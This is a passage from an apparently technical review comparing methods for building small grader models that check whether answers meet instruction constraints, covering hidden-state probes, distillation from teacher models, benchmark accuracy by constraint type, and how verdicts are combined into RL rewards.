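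and convert it into a probability that the answer satisfies the criterion:

$$p = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.2 and all other words together 0.2. The margin is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.10, and *p* is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Both values use only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A margin above zero counts as a yes.

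The third method skips the model's choice of words. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. The hidden state of the last token in a prompt can contain information about everything before it. Xie and colleagues give the frozen model a prompt containing the question, the answer and one criterion, and take the last token's hidden state at layer *ℓ*. They standardise each number using the mean and standard deviation from the training data, which gives a vector *h̃*. The probe then computes

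$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}_\ell(q, y, c) + b)$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the only things that training changes. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, this means 2,049 numbers. The loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\alpha\, z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p_i)\right]$$

where *zᵢ* is 1 if GPT-4o marked the criterion as satisfied and 0 if not, and *α* adjusts for how common satisfied criteria are. A confident wrong prediction is expensive: if *z* is 0, a *p* of 0.99 adds about 4.6 to the sum, against 0.7 for a *p* of 0.5. Xie and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each layer, then chose the layer and the cut-off that gave the best macro-F1 on the development questions.

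### Comparing the readouts

Xie and colleagues tried all three methods on Qwen3 models of four sizes, first as released and then after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's verdicts. The PointRubric scores are accuracies in which mandatory criteria have triple weight, and the science scores are macro-F1.

| Data | Model | Written | Margin | Probe | Fine-tuned: written | Fine-tuned: margin | Fine-tuned: probe |
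|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRubric | 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.560 | 0.604 | 0.820 |
| | 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.902 | 0.713 | 0.845 |
| | 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.906 |
| | 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| Science | 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 | 0.605 | 0.796 |
| | 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 | 0.520 | 0.828 |
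| | 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.845 |
| | 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 | 0.754 | 0.861 |

On the science questions, the probe did much better than written verdicts and the log-probability margin at every model size. With Qwen3-1.7B, it reached 0.835, compared with 0.443 for written verdicts and 0.449 for the log-probability margin. Even the probe on the 0.6B model did much better than the 8B model's written verdicts. On PointRubric, the gap nearly disappeared as model size increased.

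Satisfied criteria carry about 64% of the weight in PointRubric, so a grader that marked every criterion as satisfied would score about 0.64. The written verdicts of the 0.6B and 1.7B models score lower than that.

The written verdicts are mainly too lenient. Over 4,518 decisions on the science test, Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts wrongly passed a criterion in 33.7% of cases and wrongly failed one in 4.2%. The probe on the same model wrongly passed 6.7% and wrongly failed 9.0%. The published scores are consistent with about 38% of the test set's criteria being unsatisfied. If that is right, the written verdicts passed almost nine in ten of the unsatisfied criteria, while the probe passed fewer than one in five.

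In one example, about the main process that releases energy in stars, the answer was a single line naming the fusion of hydrogen into helium, but the criterion also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote that the answer satisfied the criterion, apparently because the topic matched, while the probe correctly failed it. In a quantum mechanics problem, however, the probe wrongly failed an answer for lacking a wavefunction that the answer explicitly gave. Across all decisions, only the probe was right in 33.0% and only the written verdict was right in 7.8%.

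Xie and colleagues conclude that small models contain useful information about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when their written output doesn't reliably express it. The results support this, but the comparison favours the probe. In the first three columns, only the probe has learned from GPT-4o's labels. Its cut-off is also fitted to development data, while the margin's cut-off stays at zero. A model biased towards "Yes" would do badly on the margin even if it ranked the answers well.

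The fine-tuned columns are a fairer test, with mixed results. On PointRubric, fine-tuning raised the 1.7B model's written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902, clearly above the 0.875 of the probe on the original model. On science they reached only 0.708. But the model was fine-tuned to return verdicts on a complete rubric and then tested on one criterion at a time, and this mismatch may have hurt its written verdicts. The results also didn't improve consistently with size, since the fine-tuned 1.7B model wrote better verdicts than the 4B and 8B models on both data sets.

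Xie and colleagues' study doesn't include the methods behind TinyJudge and IF-Verifier-7B. TinyJudge fine-tunes a model on single-constraint verdicts, then uses it to judge one constraint at a time. IF-Verifier-7B reasons before it decides, whereas the study's prompt for written verdicts forbids any explanation. The probe beat a small model that had to answer immediately, with either no training or training in a different format. It is still unknown whether the probe would beat a TinyJudge grader trained on the same labels.

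There is also some reason to doubt that the probe always checks the criterion. A probe at the first of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers already scores 0.738 on the science test, well above the 8B model's written verdicts, and one layer of processing isn't much for comparing an answer with a requirement. The probe may be using simpler cues, such as the wording of criteria that answers often fail, or signs of who wrote the answer. The second cue could be quite informative because the training answers come from only two sources.

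A test with answers from other models fits this suspicion. Xie and colleagues added answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B to the 300 test questions without changing the probe. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741, which still overstates its performance on the new answers because half of the enlarged set was the old ones. The probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 84.3% to 74.6%, so on the new answers alone it must have been only about 65%. Agreement for written verdicts also fell, to about 46% by the same calculation, so the new answers were probably harder to grade in general. Still, the probe's loss of almost 20 points is a good reason to sample training answers from more than two sources, particularly since the policy's own answers change during training.

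### How much data a probe needs

The probe learns quickly. Xie and colleagues varied the number of training questions for Qwen3-1.7B on the science data.

| Training questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 0.834 |

Fifty questions supply about 750 labels and 1,000 supply about 15,000, so twenty times the data added less than seven points. The method needs somewhat more labelled questions than the first column shows, because choosing the layer and the cut-off also takes labelled development questions. Xie and colleagues put the labelling cost at $2.91 at the cheaper end of their range. At half a cent per answer, this pays for 300 questions, which matches 100 for training and 200 for development.

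Most changes to the probe's design had little effect. A small neural network in place of the linear formula scored 0.840, and probes on any layer from the 16th to the last scored between 0.828 and 0.841. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens was clearly worse, at 0.761. This makes sense if the model computes its assessment at the end of the prompt, after processing the criterion.

A grader could also compare two answers without scoring either. Xie and colleagues tested Rubric-RM, an existing grader of this kind, on pairs to which GPT-4o had given different scores. Its best accuracy, counting only outputs that a script could parse, was 0.575 on PointRubric and 0.670 on science. Ranking answers by the Qwen3-1.7B probe's scores gave accuracies of 0.924 and 0.888. Comparison also scales badly, since ranking 16 answers by comparing every pair takes 120 calls, whereas scoring each answer takes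 16.

### Graders trained without a teacher's verdicts

The labels don't have to come from a teacher at all. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, got theirs from the way they produced the answers. They took 3,000 instructions, had GPT-4o propose five constraints for each, and added the constraints one at a time. A model answered every version. Call the answer to the version with the first *k* constraints *oₖ*. The model had been asked to satisfy constraint *cₖ* when it wrote *oₖ*, but not when it wrote *oₖ₋₁*. So the team labelled *oₖ* as satisfying *cₖ* and *oₖ₋₁* as violating it, without anyone checking either answer. For each constraint, the grader estimates the probability that *oₖ* satisfies *cₖ*, written *pₖ*, and the probability that *oₖ₋₁* satisfies it, written *p′ₖ*. Training minimises

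$$L = -\sum_{k} \left[\log p_k + \log(1 - p'_k)\right]$$

This is the same binary cross-entropy loss as for the probe, with assumed labels in place of GPT-4o's.

The assumption works better for some constraints than for others. An answer written before the bonsai metaphor was requested will almost never mention bonsai, so the "violated" label is nearly always right. But an answer written before the professional tone was requested may well be professional anyway, because most models explain things to a colleague that way. The label would then teach the grader to fail a good answer. The opposite error happens when the model doesn't follow a constraint it was given. Ren and colleagues found that the order of answers in their data agreed closely with human rankings (a Kendall correlation of 0.94), but this doesn't show how often individual labels are wrong for a constraint like tone.

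The graders are Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with all parameters fine-tuned and two output scores, one for "satisfied" and one for "not satisfied". A softmax turns these into a probability that the constraint is satisfied, which equals *σ* applied to the difference between the scores, as in the Yes–No margin. Each grader receives the answer and the constraint but not the rest of the instruction, so it can't check requirements that depend on the original request.

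To compare the grader with others, the team collected 50 instructions with five constraints each. Each instruction had five answers, which satisfied from one to all five of its constraints, and people ranked the answers.

| Grader | Source of training labels | Kendall correlation with people | Seconds per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None (prompted) | 0.732 | 35.7 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | Critiques by QwQ-32B | 0.612 | 7.4 |
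| Single-constraint classifier | How the answers were produced | 0.612 | 0.3 |
| Bradley–Terry model | Preferences between answers | 0.488 | 0.4 |

The classifier matched IF-Verifier-7B without training on any of that model's 130,000 critiques, and it was about 25 times as fast because it generates no text. Neither small grader matched QwQ-32B. The test is small, however, and it gave the classifier an advantage over IF-Verifier-7B because the test answers, each satisfying one more constraint than the last, closely resemble the classifier's training data.

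The last row is for a Bradley–Terry model, which learns from coarser labels. It gives each answer a single score *r* and trains on pairs in which answer *a* is better than answer *b*, minimising −log *σ*(*r*ₐ − *r*_b). It learns which answer is better overall but not which constraint made the difference, and it ranked the answers least accurately.

In *LSRIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B grader with the method and data of their earlier *Instructions are all you need*, which also derives its labels from the instructions. Three people judged whether answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met 1,800 soft constraints. Against their majority verdict, the grader had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.84. These figures are respectable, but the paper doesn't report how many of the constraints were satisfied. If it was about three quarters, as in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, a grader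 that passed everything would have had a precision of about 0.75.

The method in *Beyond the Trade-off* is only partly "without a teacher", because GPT-4o still wrote the constraints. The method removes the teacher's judgement of the answers, and with it the teacher's leniency, but the grader inherits the errors of an assumption about how models respond to instructions.

### What a teacher can supply beyond labels

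A large model can provide much more information about an answer than a yes or no, and *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to use more of it. Its graders score whole answers rather than single constraints. The student is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the teacher is either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B. The baseline is a Bradley–Terry model trained only on the teacher's choice between two answers. *RM-Distiller* adds three other kinds of information from the teacher.

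Two independently written answers differ in length, layout and style as well as quality, so a student grader can learn to prefer the longer one and still be right fairly often. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the teacher explain what is wrong with the rejected answer and correct it with as few changes as possible. In their example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list. The rejected answer recommends `L[0]`, and the revised one is identical except that it recommends `L[-1]`, so the student can't use length or style to tell them apart. The team discards pairs in which the revision changed too little or barely raised the teacher's score.

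Another is the size of the difference. The teacher gives both answers a score, *s*, and the student learns to reproduce the gap between the better answer *y*_w and the worse one *y*_l:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \left(\left[r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right] - \left[s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\right]\right)^2$$

If the teacher scores the answers 8 and 5, the loss is zero when the student's scores are exactly 3 apart. A Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing them further apart and treat a trivial improvement the same as correcting a serious error. To keep the scores consistent, the teacher's input when it scores the revision includes the score it gave the rejected answer and its own diagnosis.

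The third is the teacher's own writing. Training a language model only to output scores can damage its grasp of language, so Zhou and colleagues also train the student to predict the teacher's answers, token by token. With an open teacher that shares the student's vocabulary, the student can match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token as well. With GPT-4o only the text is available. The full loss is

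$$L_{\text{total}} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, L_{\text{margin}} + L_{\text{reg}}$$

where *L*_reg is the language-modelling part, *α* sets the weight of predicting the teacher's text and *β* the weight of matching its probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues added the components one after another and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which the grader has to pick the better of two answers.

| Training | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
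|---|---|---|
| Teacher's choices only | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| + size of the difference | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| + revised answers | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| + predicting the teacher's text | 79.5 | 80.2 |

Each addition helped with both teachers. Because the team tested only one order, the table doesn't show what any component would contribute by itself.

On Peng and colleagues' IFBench, the student outscored both of its teachers. It scored 57.9 after learning from GPT-4o, which scored 50.8, and 57.7 after learning from Qwen3-14B, which scored 54.2. The baseline students scored 50.2 and 52.5. Revision is a plausible explanation, because when a teacher corrects a known fault, the revised answer is fairly certain to be better than the original, even if the teacher would have been unreliable at choosing between two unrelated answers. *Beyond the Trade-off* similarly gets its labels by producing answers that should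 differ in one known respect.

The same approach could train a grader that checks a single constraint. A teacher could remove the bonsai metaphor from a good answer and leave the rest alone, which would give the grader a clean example of a violation. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, and their method needs several teacher calls for each pair instead of one. The extra calls helped when instructions were scarce. With GPT-4o as the teacher and only 1,000 instructions, RM-Distiller scored 76.1 on RewardBench, while the baseline scored 50.3, no better than guessing, and needed 10,000 instructions to reach 70.3.

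## Accuracy on different kinds of constraint

A grader can be reliable on one kind of constraint and nearly useless on another, and an average over both hides this. The clearest gap in accuracy is between constraints that a program can check and those it can't.

### Hard and soft constraints

The IFBench trial that led Peng and colleagues to combine scripts with a large judge shows this gap. They measured how often each grader picked the better answer, separately for pairs in which the worse answer broke only hard constraints and pairs in which it broke only soft ones.

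| Grader | Hard pairs | Soft pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Scripts for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Most of these scores are below the 50% that random picking would get. Ties would explain this, since giving both answers the same score presumably counts as a failure. Scripts can't check tone or content, so they would score the two answers equally on most soft pairs. The 13.2% therefore more likely means that they usually can't tell the answers apart than that they usually prefer the worse one. This matters in GRPO because equal scores provide no training signal, while a wrong order trains the policy in the wrong direction.

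QwQ-32B did worse on hard pairs than on soft ones, especially on length and keywords. Peng and colleagues suggest that the cause is counting. A language model processes text as tokens, not whole words, and doesn't keep an exact tally. To check the 150-word limit in the bonsai instruction, it has to estimate the length or write out a count. An estimate is good enough for an answer of 80 or 300 words, but not for one of 155. Keyword constraints can also involve counting, as when a word has to appear exactly three times. The results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fit this explanation. It is more than twice the size of QwQ-32B but doesn't reason before it answers, and it trailed QwQ-32B by 11.8 points on hard pairs and only 2.8 on soft ones.

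The scripts' 60.6% on hard pairs isn't high either. Some constraints look checkable by code but need a judgement first. Wen and colleagues give two examples. One requires ten titles of no more than eight words each, so a script has to find the titles before it can count their words. The other requires every adjective that expresses a feeling to be in bold. Code can find the bold words but can't identify which adjectives express feelings. The bonsai instruction would have the same problem if its word limit applied only to the part about pruning.

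### Results by category

IF-RewardBench, a benchmark by Wen and colleagues, divides constraints more finely and relies mainly on human labels. It has 842 instructions: 393 single requests, 202 longer conversations and 247 with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's). Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 answers. All answers to a given instruction come from the same model, which limits differences in writing quality unrelated to the constraints. On average, an instruction has 5.4 constraints and about seven answers.

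Two annotators judged each answer independently, and a third person checked every disagreement and about a third of the remaining cases. Wen and colleagues used a checking script instead for instructions that came with one, which were 218 of the 842 according to their list of sources. The first two annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. Chance agreement is high because most constraints are satisfied.

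The benchmark also tests ranking. One answer counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. If one answer to the bonsai instruction breaks only the word limit and another lacks only the metaphor, neither ranks above the other. Annotators reviewed the resulting pairs and kept the 71.2% that both reviewers considered correct and unambiguous.

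Judges were generally most accurate on numerical constraints, such as writing a 15-line poem, and on format constraints. They were least accurate on style (tone, genre, emotion and narrative perspective) and situation (roles and scenarios, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War). These two categories also had the widest gap between judges and people.

Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may be a poor fit for style and situation because these depend on social context, and that a finer scale might work better. This is plausible for borderline cases. But the people in the comparison also gave yes-or-no verdicts, and they matched the labels far more often than the judges did, even though they hadn't worked on the original labels. If these constraints were mainly a matter of taste, people should have had trouble too. Their results suggest that readers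 largely agree on whether an answer sounds like Churchill, and that the judges miss part of what readers notice.

The ranking of categories seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' finding that a large judge was especially poor at length, but differences between the tests could explain this. GPT-4o labelled Peng and colleagues' IFBench, so a judge can score well on soft constraints there by agreeing with another language model, whereas in IF-RewardBench it has to agree with people. The categories differ too. IF-RewardBench classes keywords, one of QwQ-32B's weak points, as content, and its numerical category includes easy counts, such as giving two different solutions. Several of the judges that Wen and colleagues tested are also newer and may count better. A script counts exactly, so neither result is a reason to use a model to check a plain word limit.

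Judges were also more accurate on single constraints and on lists in which everything applies at once than on sequences of steps and on conditions. For example, one conditional instruction in the benchmark asks for a painting to be described in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. A judge has to decide whether the painting contains an animal before it can check the language, and if it gets this wrong, it will fault a correct answer. Accuracy also fell as the number of constraints rose. Stronger models' answers were harder to judge, which is a concern when the model being graded improves during training.

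Some judges failed badly when the system prompt and the user disagreed. In one case, the system prompt required exactly three bullet points and the user then asked for five. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges preferred the answer with five when they compared whole answers. On 50 instructions from a source where such conflicts are common, the Kendall correlation with the correct ranking was −0.57 for GLM-4.6 and −0.45 for Qwen3-32B, which means both put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one. A checklist of the constraints that apply avoids much of this problem because the judge no longer has to decide whose instructions take priority. With a checklist, the stronger judges did about as well on system prompts as on single requests.

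### Satisfied and violated constraints

Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints. Comparing the two shows how much leniency the score for satisfied constraints does not reveal. The last two rows of the table are calculated for graders that always give the same verdict.

| Judge | F1, satisfied | F1, violated | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
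| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Always "satisfied" | 0.854 | 0 | – |
| Always "violated" | 0 | 0.405 | – |

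On satisfied constraints, Qwen3-32B scores 0.853, almost the same as a grader that never reads the answer (0.854), and people score only 0.07 higher. These scores alone would make every judge from Qwen3-8B to Gemini-3-Pro look respectable. On violated constraints, Gemini-3-Pro comes fairly close to people, while Qwen3-8B scores less than half as high as people and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about a fifth as high. The baselines for graders that don't read the answer are approximate because Wen and colleagues compute F1 for each example before averaging.

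The F1 score on violations can also be misleading. A grader that rejected everything would score about 0.405, higher than Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same problem to a lesser degree. Its F1 on violations is slightly higher than Qwen3-8B's, but it wrongly marks many more satisfied constraints as violated, and its ranking of answers barely correlates with the correct one. Of the three measures, the Kendall correlation is the closest to what matters for GRPO, and it shows that the untrained models under 10 billion parameters were poor graders.

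These figures probably understate what small models can do, because the judges graded all of an instruction's constraints in one pass. In Zeng and colleagues' human-labelled test, every judge was more precise on soft constraints when it graded them one at a time.

Reasoning also helped. When Wen and colleagues switched it off, the Kendall correlation fell from 0.285 to 0.253 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.422 to 0.284 for GLM-4.6. A majority vote over seven attempts raised GLM-4.6 to 0.484 but Qwen3-32B only to 0.298. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so most of Qwen3-32B's errors are probably consistent. In distillation, taking the majority of several verdicts from a teacher will therefore make its labels less noisy but won't remove a tendency to overlook violations.

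Training a small model to score answers isn't enough to make it an accurate grader either. Wen and colleagues tested reward models trained on preferences between whole answers. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.133. Qwen3-32B, which had no reward-model training, reached 0.129 when it compared whole answers and 0.285 when it worked through a checklist. The reward models had learned to judge which answers are generally preferable, which is a different task from checking whether an answer meets five specific requirements.

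Wen and colleagues tested how much judge accuracy matters in practice. They collected eight answers to each of 300 new instructions, had people check every answer against its constraints, and then had judges pick the best answer to each instruction. With a checklist, Gemini-3-Flash picked answers that satisfied 85.1% of constraints on average, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3-8B and 80.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gap is small given that the judges' Kendall correlations were 0.572, 0.230 and 0.094, respectively. Eight answers from the same model often satisfy much the same constraints, which limits how much a good choice can gain. A grader's errors could matter more in reinforcement learning, because they accumulate over hundreds of updates.

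### When violations are easier to catch than compliance

Judges are not lenient in every test. In *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested four large judges on 500 constraints taken from real conversations. For each constraint, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it.

| Judge | Compliant answers accepted | Violations caught |
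|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

These judges caught nearly all violations but were too strict with compliant answers, the reverse of the pattern for most judges in IF-RewardBench. The way Canaverde and colleagues built the test probably explains much of the difference. A model told to break a constraint tends to break it thoroughly. If the constraint is a professional tone, the model may fill its answer with slang, which almost any judge will notice. An ordinary model's failure is more likely to be slight, such as one condescending sentence in an otherwise professional answer.

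The constraints were also unusually clear. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if several models agreed on whether answers satisfied it in at least 70% of trials, and three of those models were among the four judges in the table. They left out constraints on content. They checked only a sample of the answers by hand, so some answers labelled compliant may have broken their constraint, and a judge would have been right to reject those.

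PointRubric, which also includes answers written in order to fail, probably flatters small graders for the same reason.

### Distilled graders compared with their teacher

Zeng and colleagues tested TinyJudge on its held-out data. They used the average of five verdicts from TinyJudge's teacher, Gemini 3.0 Pro, as the correct answer for each case.

| Grader | Precision against Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|
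| TinyJudge specialists, 0.6B | 0.852 |
| TinyJudge specialists, 1.7B | 0.878 |
| TinyJudge specialists, 4B | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.795 |

The specialists clearly outperformed a model many times their size, and the 4B version's lead of almost 12 points over Qwen3-32B is the basis for the paper's main claim about reward precision. However, the test measures how well each model predicts Gemini's verdicts, and only the specialists had trained on those verdicts. If Gemini regularly accepts slightly informal answers as professional, a specialist can learn to do the same and be marked correct, while Qwen3-32B is marked wrong for rejecting them, even if most people would agree with it.

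It's also unclear whether the numbers measure precision or plain agreement. Zeng and colleagues call them precision but describe them as alignment with the reference. If they are precision in the usual sense, they depend on the share of cases where the response satisfied the constraint. If that share were three quarters, a grader that passed every response would score 0.75, slightly above Qwen3-8B.

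Zeng and colleagues combine the three specialist graders in each figure they report, without a breakdown by style, structure and semantic constraints. An overall 0.852 could come from three equally good graders or from scores such as 0.93 on semantic constraints and 0.79 on style. The second is realistic, given how much trouble large judges have with style.

### From agreement with the teacher to agreement with people

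A grader that agrees closely with its teacher can have a wide range of possible agreement rates with people. Suppose a teacher agrees with people on 88.7% of verdicts and a grader agrees with the teacher on 91.3%. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the teacher disagrees with people on 113 and the grader disagrees with the teacher on 87.

If none of the 87 departures fall on the teacher's errors, the grader keeps all 113 errors and adds 87 of its own. It is wrong on 200 verdicts and agrees with people on 80.0%. If all 87 fall on the teacher's errors, each departure corrects one, because there are only two possible verdicts. The grader is then wrong on just 26 and agrees with people on 97.4%. If the departures are unrelated to the teacher's errors, about 10 of them correct an error, and agreement comes to about 82%. In general, with teacher–people agreement *a* and grader–teacher agreement *b*, the unrelated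 case gives

$$P(\text{grader agrees with people}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

The true accuracy is probably somewhat above 82%. Borderline answers are difficult for both the grader and its teacher, so the grader is more likely to disagree with the teacher where the teacher is also more likely to be wrong. A small model may also average out some of the teacher's random mistakes when it trains on many labels. It won't average out consistent leniency, because that is part of the pattern it learns.

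The example is only an illustration, because it combines the 91.3% result for the 4B specialists with the 88.7% precision of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Zeng and colleagues' human-labelled test of soft constraints. The same calculation gives about 77% for the 0.6B specialists, which make up the main version of TinyJudge.

Qwen3-32B may be about as accurate as the 4B specialists by human standards, despite its low score against Gemini. In the human-labelled test, it had a precision of 83.5% when it judged soft constraints one at a time. If it agreed with people at that rate, and its errors were unrelated to Gemini's, it would agree with Gemini on only about 76% of verdicts. Its measured score against Gemini was slightly higher, at 79.5%. The specialists' 12-point advantage in precision may therefore come mostly from using Gemini as the reference, though they would still need far less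 compute to run.

### Human checks of teacher labels

Xie and colleagues checked the labels from their teacher model, GPT-4o, against their own. Members of the team labelled 100 answers from the PointRubric test set, two for each of 50 questions, on all six criteria without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the 600 decisions, counting each mandatory criterion three times, and preferred the same answer in 96% of pairs. The 96% figure overstates agreement because the team had chosen pairs whose two answers GPT-4o had scored differently.

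Agreement was lower on the soft criteria, such as completeness, clarity and specificity, than on the mandatory ones. Xie and colleagues don't give separate figures, but the weights limit the possible values. The two mandatory criteria in each rubric carry 60% of the total weight. If agreement on those were perfect, an overall figure of 90.9% would require at least 77% agreement on the soft criteria. If it were 95%, the soft criteria would need about 85%. Two thirds of the labels are for soft criteria, which carry only 40% of the weight, so the 90.9% overstates the quality of a typical label.

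The earlier calculation can be repeated with better-matched figures here, because both comparisons use PointRubric and the same weights. The Qwen3-1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o on 87.5% of weighted decisions. Its agreement with people could therefore be anywhere from 78.4% to 96.6%, and would be about 81% if its disagreements with GPT-4o were unrelated to GPT-4o's errors. The estimates for this probe and the 4B specialists are nearly the same, although they rest on different teachers, data and measures.

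Changing the teacher would also change many of the labels. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 grade a sample of 99 answers that GPT-4o had already graded, and the two models agreed on 85.3% of criteria. In the science test, the 1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84.3%. If the samples are comparable, the probe predicts GPT-4o's verdicts about as well as GPT-5 does. GPT-5 may still be the better grader, because some of its disagreements may be corrections. But the similar agreement rates suggest that a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels can improve little on this measure except by learning GPT-4o's particular habits.

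### A small grader tested against people

Ren and colleagues compared the 7B grader used in *LSRIF* directly with human labels, so a teacher model's errors don't affect the result. On 600 instructions with three soft constraints each, the grader had a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.86. Under the guidelines, annotators counted partial compliance as a violation, which makes the test stricter and closer to what is needed for training.

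These scores don't show how many violations the grader caught, because that depends on the share of constraints that were satisfied, which is unreported. The table shows what three possible shares would imply.

| Constraints satisfied | Violations caught | Precision from passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 62% | 0.75 |
| 85% | 29% | 0.85 |

At 75%, the grader would catch about three in five violations, and its precision would be clearly higher than that of a grader that passed everything. At 85%, it would catch three in ten, and its precision would be barely higher.

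The 21 types of constraint that Ren and colleagues class as soft include tone, persona and a particular author's style, but also the number of paragraphs and the use of lowercase letters, which code can check. If the test drew on all of these types, the easier ones may have raised the average, and the grader's precision on tone could be well below 0.87.

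## Turning verdicts into a reward

The rule that combines a grader's verdicts into a reward determines how much an answer loses by breaking one constraint and how much harm a wrong verdict does.

### Three formulas

In TinyJudge, Zeng and colleagues add the average result of the scripts to the average verdict of the specialist graders:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n(I, y) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} g_k(I, y)$$

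Here *hₙ* is 1 if answer *y* to instruction *I* passes the *n*-th script and 0 otherwise, and *gₖ* is the yes-or-no verdict of the *k*-th specialist. The reward runs from 0 to 2. If an instruction has two hard and two soft constraints, an answer that breaks exactly one of them gets 1.5.

The bonsai instruction has a style constraint (the tone) and a semantic one (the metaphor) but no structure constraint, and Zeng and colleagues don't say what happens to the structure specialist in such a case. If they leave it out, *M* is 2 and omitting the metaphor lowers the reward by 0.5, the same as exceeding the word limit. If they count the absent constraint as satisfied, *M* is 3 and omitting the metaphor lowers the reward by only 0.33. If the structure specialist runs anyway, it judges a requirement that doesn't exist, and any noise in its verdicts counts as much as the verdict on tone. This could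 affect most of the training data, because Zeng and colleagues added one soft constraint to each instruction they prepared for the specialists. If the policy's instructions are similar, two of the three specialists usually have nothing to judge.

VerIF averages two all-or-nothing scores, one for the hard constraints *C*_h and one for the soft constraints *C*_s:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Code}(y, C_h) + \mathrm{LLM}(y, C_s)\right]$$

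An answer that breaks a single constraint therefore loses half the reward. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the two terms as an alternative, which would give 0 to an answer that breaks any constraint. The difference in reward range between VerIF and TinyJudge doesn't matter, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged.

Xie and colleagues use a weighted average of the probe's probabilities:

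$$R = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\, p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

where *pⱼ* is the probability that the answer satisfies criterion *j* and *wⱼ* is the criterion's weight. They take absolute values because criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights in the original science rubrics. With PointRubric's weights (3 for each of two mandatory criteria and 1 for each of four soft ones), failing a mandatory criterion would cost 0.3 and failing a soft one 0.1, provided the probe was certain of every verdict.

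When the probe is less certain about some criteria than others, the stated weights can misrepresent how much each criterion affects the reward. Suppose it gives 0.95 to answers that avoid a forbidden word and 0.05 to answers that use it, but 0.6 to a professional tone and 0.4 to an unprofessional one. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the right verdicts on both criteria. But with equal weights, using the forbidden word lowers the reward 4.5 times as much as getting the tone wrong. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem and the opposite one, in which a judge's probabilities all lie so close to 0 or 1 that the reward is almost the same as one built from yes-or-no verdicts.

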